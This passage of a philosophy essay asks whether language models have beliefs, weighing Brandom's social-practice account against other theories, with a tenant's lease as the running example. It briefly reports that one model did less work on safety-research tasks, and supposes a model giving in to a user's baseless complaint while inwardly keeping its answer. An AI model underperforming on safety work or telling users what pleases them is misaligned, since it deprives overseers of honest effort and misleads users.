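| The trained weights | Yes, on this and countless other questions | Retraining by the developer |
| One conversation | No, because two speakers disagree | The tenant can reopen Monday's chat and object |
| The character | Yes, if both chats present the same one | Someone can show one chat what the other said |
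| An agent with lasting memory | Yes, if it had both conversations | The agent can compare its notes and correct the wrong answer |

For an ordinary chatbot, the best candidate for the believer is the single conversation, because the tenant can ask for reasons and get a claim withdrawn there. But most people would find it odd to count each conversation as a separate believer. The flatmate would say "It told you the opposite," and would not think she had met a different speaker.

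Brandom's account suggests that how people and models treat the two chats could help to settle this. Suppose the tenant pastes her flatmate's answer into Monday's chat. The model might treat it as a stranger's remark and consider only whether it is true. Or it might accept that it has given two conflicting answers and say which one it withdraws. If models regularly did this, and users regularly held them to it, both would be treating the character as bound in one conversation by what it said in another. People's attitudes can't make a thermostat a speaker, but they may help to determine which conversations a speaker's commitments cover.

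### The letting agency

People already extend commitments in this way with companies. Suppose two clerks at the letting agency give the tenant and her flatmate opposite answers. People still treat the agency as able to make commitments, even though it has no single mind. The tenant can complain to the agency about what its clerk told her, even if that clerk has since left. Somebody there has to read the lease, decide which answer was right and tell both tenants. None of the staff needs to remember both conversations, because the agency has files, a manager and a complaints procedure.

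So when one model gives contradictory answers in two chats, this shows that nothing reconciles the answers, but not that nothing is there to be committed. A developer could connect the model's conversations through a shared record, have the system search the record for conflicts, and pass corrections on to the people who received the wrong answer. Such a system could stand by a claim from one conversation to the next, much as the agency does.

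The comparison fails in one respect, though, because each clerk could make claims and answer for them before she joined the agency, and she recognizes the tenant in the ordinary way when they talk. The agency combines what its clerks can already do. A shared record would do the same for a model's conversations only if the model could already take the tenant's reasons into account in each one and hold her to what she had said. Connecting a thousand copies of the scripted chatbot would make their stock replies very consistent, but the tenant would still have no one to argue with.

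## Do other theories of belief and meaning reach a different verdict?

Hardly any philosophers would say that the letting agency's scripted chatbot has beliefs. Philosophers disagree much more about the language model that read the tenant's lease, and the social-practice account is only one way to decide whether it has beliefs. Some would look inside the network for a state that represents the deposit as refundable. Others would ask whether assuming the model has this belief helps predict what it does, or whether the model intended anything by its words.

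### What researchers have found inside

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on inner representations. A state that represents something should carry information about it and affect what the system does. It should take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and its structure should match the structure of what it represents. It should also result from selection, as an eye results from evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is enough like selection because it keeps the settings that reduce errors.

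One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but it usually produced legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the sixty-four squares from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

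This doesn't prove that the network itself kept track of the board, since the probe might have computed the position from traces of the moves. So the researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent a particular square, and the network's moves then fit the altered board. The network also did just as well on a quarter of the game's openings, which the researchers had left out of its training.

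In another experiment, a network was trained on clock arithmetic, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. It first memorized its training examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there, and it then discarded the memorized answers.

This looks like the highest of the three levels of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish. On the first level a network has concepts, on the second it tracks facts that connect them, and on the third it has found a compact procedure that covers many facts it would otherwise have to memorize. These were small networks trained for one task, but a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, provides related evidence. It uses the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and when it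 writes verse it picks possible rhymes before it writes the line.

However, Othello-GPT may rely on thousands of separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict. Millière and Buckner add that no evidence shows it using its representation of the board to try out future moves, as a person planning a game would.

Inner-state theorists also need to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. We can say that the frog mistook the bee for a fly only if the state is supposed to detect flies alone. Many theorists appeal to what evolution, or training in the case of a model, selected the state to do. So they need norms as much as Brandom does, but they look for them in the system's history instead of a community's practices.

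### From representing to believing

A network can represent a game board without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs must also guide action in a stable way, and they leave open whether a model's states do this. One reason for doubt is that models can behave very differently when someone rewords a prompt. An agent that writes and tests software for hours seems to have a plan, but its goals come from the user's instructions, and it starts each session afresh unless it has a memory.

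Researchers have also looked for a state that marks what a model takes to be true, with disappointing results. Millière and Buckner describe probes that could tell true statements from false ones but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. These probes may have learned to recognize something superficial, such as whether a sentence is a simple one of the kind found in an encyclopaedia.

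That is a failure of the probes, and the models may still have beliefs that nobody has found. But it shows that people won't call an inner state a belief unless it respects incompatibilities. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence against it, a requirement even closer to Brandom's. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can meet this requirement within a conversation.

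The two approaches can reach different verdicts when a model says something it may not believe. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's answers may be unstable because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and lies to achieve it. Suppose the model gives in to a baseless complaint from the tenant while some inner state still represents its original answer as correct. An inner-state theorist could say that the model never changed its mind. On Brandom's account, the model has publicly withdrawn its claim. To find out whether it still acknowledges the commitment, one would check whether it still uses the claim as a premise, for example in the tenant's budget.

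### Beliefs without assertions

Dennett's intentional stance needs no evidence from inside the network. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) applied it to ChatGPT, choosing it because it would be generous to models. He asked where the novelist Balzac was married, and ChatGPT said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where the bride was, whether Balzac was in Rome on the wedding day, and where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. ChatGPT's replies were all consistent with its first answer.

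Someone could have predicted where ChatGPT would send Sally by assuming it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, but not by knowing only that engineers had built it to give appropriate answers. On Dennett's theory, being predictable in this way is enough for ChatGPT to have that belief, along with millions of others.

Under the intentional stance, we credit a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish thinks a language model has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer. To predict the computer's moves, we have to assume that it wants to play chess, but not that it enjoys the game or wants to impress anyone. Similarly, he thinks a model wants only to play the "chat game", in which the aim is to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. On this view, the model in the tenant example had many beliefs about her lease, but it didn't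 assert anything or advise her.

Frankish argues that people, unlike chatbots, do more than play the chat game. What people say is connected with all the other things they do, and we need to attribute many more desires to them to make sense of the whole. This was a good reason to treat the chatbots of 2024 differently from people, but it is weaker for agents that send emails and spend hours on a programming task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did less work when a task was for safety research, which nobody would have expected if they thought it wanted only to play the chat game. Frankish's method may therefore now support attributing more desires to language models than he allowed.

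Frankish describes a second kind of belief, which he calls a superbelief. A superbelief is a commitment to using a claim as a premise, so it is close to what Brandom means by a belief. For example, someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it might conclude that she should leave the crackers alone, and do so. But Frankish thinks people can have superbeliefs only because they also have the simpler beliefs that other animals have. He compares a language model to a penthouse without the lower floors, because it has the machinery for explicit reasoning but not the basic abilities needed to put such reasoning to use.

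### The case for attributing everything

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They take it as a simple observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows about that subject, and that anything that knows things believes them. They add that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions and goals.

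Cappelen and Dever argue that behaving in a certain way is excellent evidence of having a mind, not that it is what having a mind consists in. They think people are very good at recognizing minds, and would put the success rate well above 99%. Even ELIZA didn't fool people for long. A vice-president who typed to it without knowing what it was complained after four of its sentences that the conversation was ridiculous.

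People could have achieved this record just by listening for sensible talk, because until recently nothing without a mind could hold a long and sensible conversation. If language models are the first things that can talk sensibly without having minds, our past success tells us little about them. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we detect minds by recognizing people, and point out that we readily credit fictional creatures with minds even if their bodies are nothing like ours. That suggests we don't judge by appearance, but we may still be judging by whether something talks sensibly.

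The rest of their argument is more persuasive. Anyone who grants that the model answered the tenant's question but denies that it knew anything about leases has to explain why it so often gets such questions right. Brandom would object to the earlier premise that ChatGPT answers questions. In his sense, answering a question means making a claim that one has to stand by, so this premise already assumes much of what critics deny.

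### Did the model mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

In one of their examples, Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. She needn't have thought about her intention. It is enough that she has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that the animal concept led her to speak.

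Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing comparable to Sita's two concepts. They say a model gives "bat" the same numerical code whatever the word means, and its training teaches it only which tokens are likely to follow others. But the code is the same only at the start. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network revises the code to reflect the surrounding words, so "bat" gets a different code in a sentence about cricket than in one about caves. These codes could at least be candidates for the model's counterparts to Sita's concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that any set of codes has infinitely many possible interpretations.

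Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar reply to theories on which words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. On these theories, "and" means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". If a model's outputs follow this pattern, its "and" should have the same meaning. But an electronic component called an AND-gate also follows the pattern, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, and the gate isn't saying anything. The pattern doesn't even determine which word the gate would be using, because the gate computes "and" if "on" stands for true, but "or" if "on" stands for false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if A and B already express claims, and they deny that anything a model produces does so.

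This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the right pattern is enough for meaning. Brandom doesn't think so, because his own gerrymandering objection is that a pattern always fits more than one rule. For him, inferential roles belong to sentences that people use to make claims and hold one another to those claims. The tenant asked the model for its reasons and used page nine to challenge them, which nobody does with an AND-gate. Whether this makes the model's sentences claims of its own depends on whether the model is answerable for them, and the AND-gate example doesn't help settle that.

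Hattiangadi argued earlier that Brandom couldn't say what makes a community follow one rule and not another. Brandom could also raise this objection against her own view. If Sita's concept gives her word its meaning, something must make that concept apply to flying mammals, and appealing to a further intention of Sita's would start a regress.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire knowledge from a model's outputs, even if the outputs are meaningless, by reading them as if someone had written them. They compare the outputs to a trail in the sand that an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence, which a passer-by would automatically read in the same way. They call the result "ersatz meaning". But the ant's trail would be an accident, whereas a model would change its sentence if the tenant gave it a different lease.

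Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that meaning is "a low bar". They hold that a proper theory of human language already applies to chatbots, and that we can call chatbots' outputs meaningful without supposing that chatbots have intentions, rationality or any other mental states. On this view, the model's sentence about the deposit was meaningful whether or not the model believed it.

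The dispute therefore matters more to critics of the social-practice case than to its defenders. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, there is no claim for the model to be committed to. If Stone and Stojnić are right, that obstacle disappears, but defenders still have to show that the model is committed to what it wrote.

### Could a lookup table have beliefs?

Brandom says so little about what must go on inside a speaker that his account may seem too generous. Blockhead, a machine Ned Block described in 1981, raises this worry. It holds a conversation by looking up everything said so far in a giant table and printing the reply stored beside it.

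Nobody could build it. If a conversation consists of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are

1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

possible conversations. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them made sense, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

But if Blockhead did exist, it would always make the right move. It would withdraw its claim about the deposit if the tenant cited page nine, and stand by it if she only sounded annoyed. Since Brandom accepts a Turing test with no time limit, he seems bound to accept Blockhead as a speaker. He could reply that any finite table eventually runs out, but one covering every conversation of up to a hundred years would outlast any tester.

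He might say instead that the programmers are the real speakers. They had to decide in advance how to answer a tenant who cites page nine, and Blockhead only delivers their answer. This is plausible, but it wouldn't apply if the table had come about by chance, because then nobody would have chosen the answers.

A better reply starts from what it means to use a claim as a premise. When Nadia gave up her claim that the pipe was copper, that one change of mind gave her a reason both to take it out of the copper box and to change what she would tell the dealer. Blockhead's entries aren't connected in this way. If it withdraws its claim about the deposit and then leaves the money out of the tenant's budget, the two replies agree only because each entry happens to be right, and a programmer could rewrite one without affecting the other. Blockhead never works out what follows from anything, so it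 is hard to see how it could be keeping score.

If this is right, grasping a norm partly consists in having some internal organization. This requires only that accepting or giving up a claim affect a range of other things the speaker says and does, through some process that connects them. That process needn't involve inner sentences or resemble a brain. Brandom doesn't state this requirement, but it fits his view that a report must be able to serve as a premise. A defender who would rather not add it can accept the odd conclusion that Blockhead, a machine nobody will ever encounter, has beliefs.

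Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding, so they don't need to choose. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we should suspect him of murder, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. Likewise, the mere possibility of Blockhead doesn't weaken the evidence that ChatGPT understands people.

Actual language models aren't lookup tables. They memorize some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner note that models can memorize only a limited amount and that they produce text that isn't in their training data. Even if Othello-GPT uses rules of thumb, each rule applies to many board positions.

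For real models, then, internal workings matter mainly as evidence of how the models will behave in new cases. The clock-arithmetic network got its training examples right both before and after it learned a general method, so nobody could have used those examples alone to tell the two stages apart. Researchers can test a model on only so many leases. Knowing how it reached its answers would help them judge whether to trust its answers about other leases.

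Such evidence also needs careful interpretation. Cappelen and Dever imagine that whenever people thought about Aristotle, an Argentina-shaped group of neurons fired. This wouldn't show that they were thinking about Argentina. Failing to find a rule inside a speaker also doesn't show that she isn't following it. She might build sentences using shortcuts and rely on other people to correct her when the results break the rules. Part of what makes her a rule-follower would then lie in the community, as Brandom thinks.

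| Theory | What it requires | Verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Inner representation (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Inner states that represent the world and guide action in a stable way | They have representations, but it is an open question whether they have beliefs |
| Intentional stance (Frankish) | Behaviour that people can best predict by assuming beliefs and desires | They have many beliefs and one desire, and assert nothing |
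| Behaviour as evidence (Cappelen and Dever) | Strong evidence of understanding and answering, without stronger evidence against | They have beliefs, desires and intentions, and make assertions |
| Speaker intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Intentions, which may be implicit, that settle what the words mean | Their outputs are meaningless |
| Meaning without intentions (Stone and Stojnić) | No mental states at all | Their outputs are meaningful, whether or not they have beliefs |
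| Social practice (Brandom) | A standing in the practice of giving and asking for reasons | They make many of the right moves, but philosophers dispute whether they are answerable for them |
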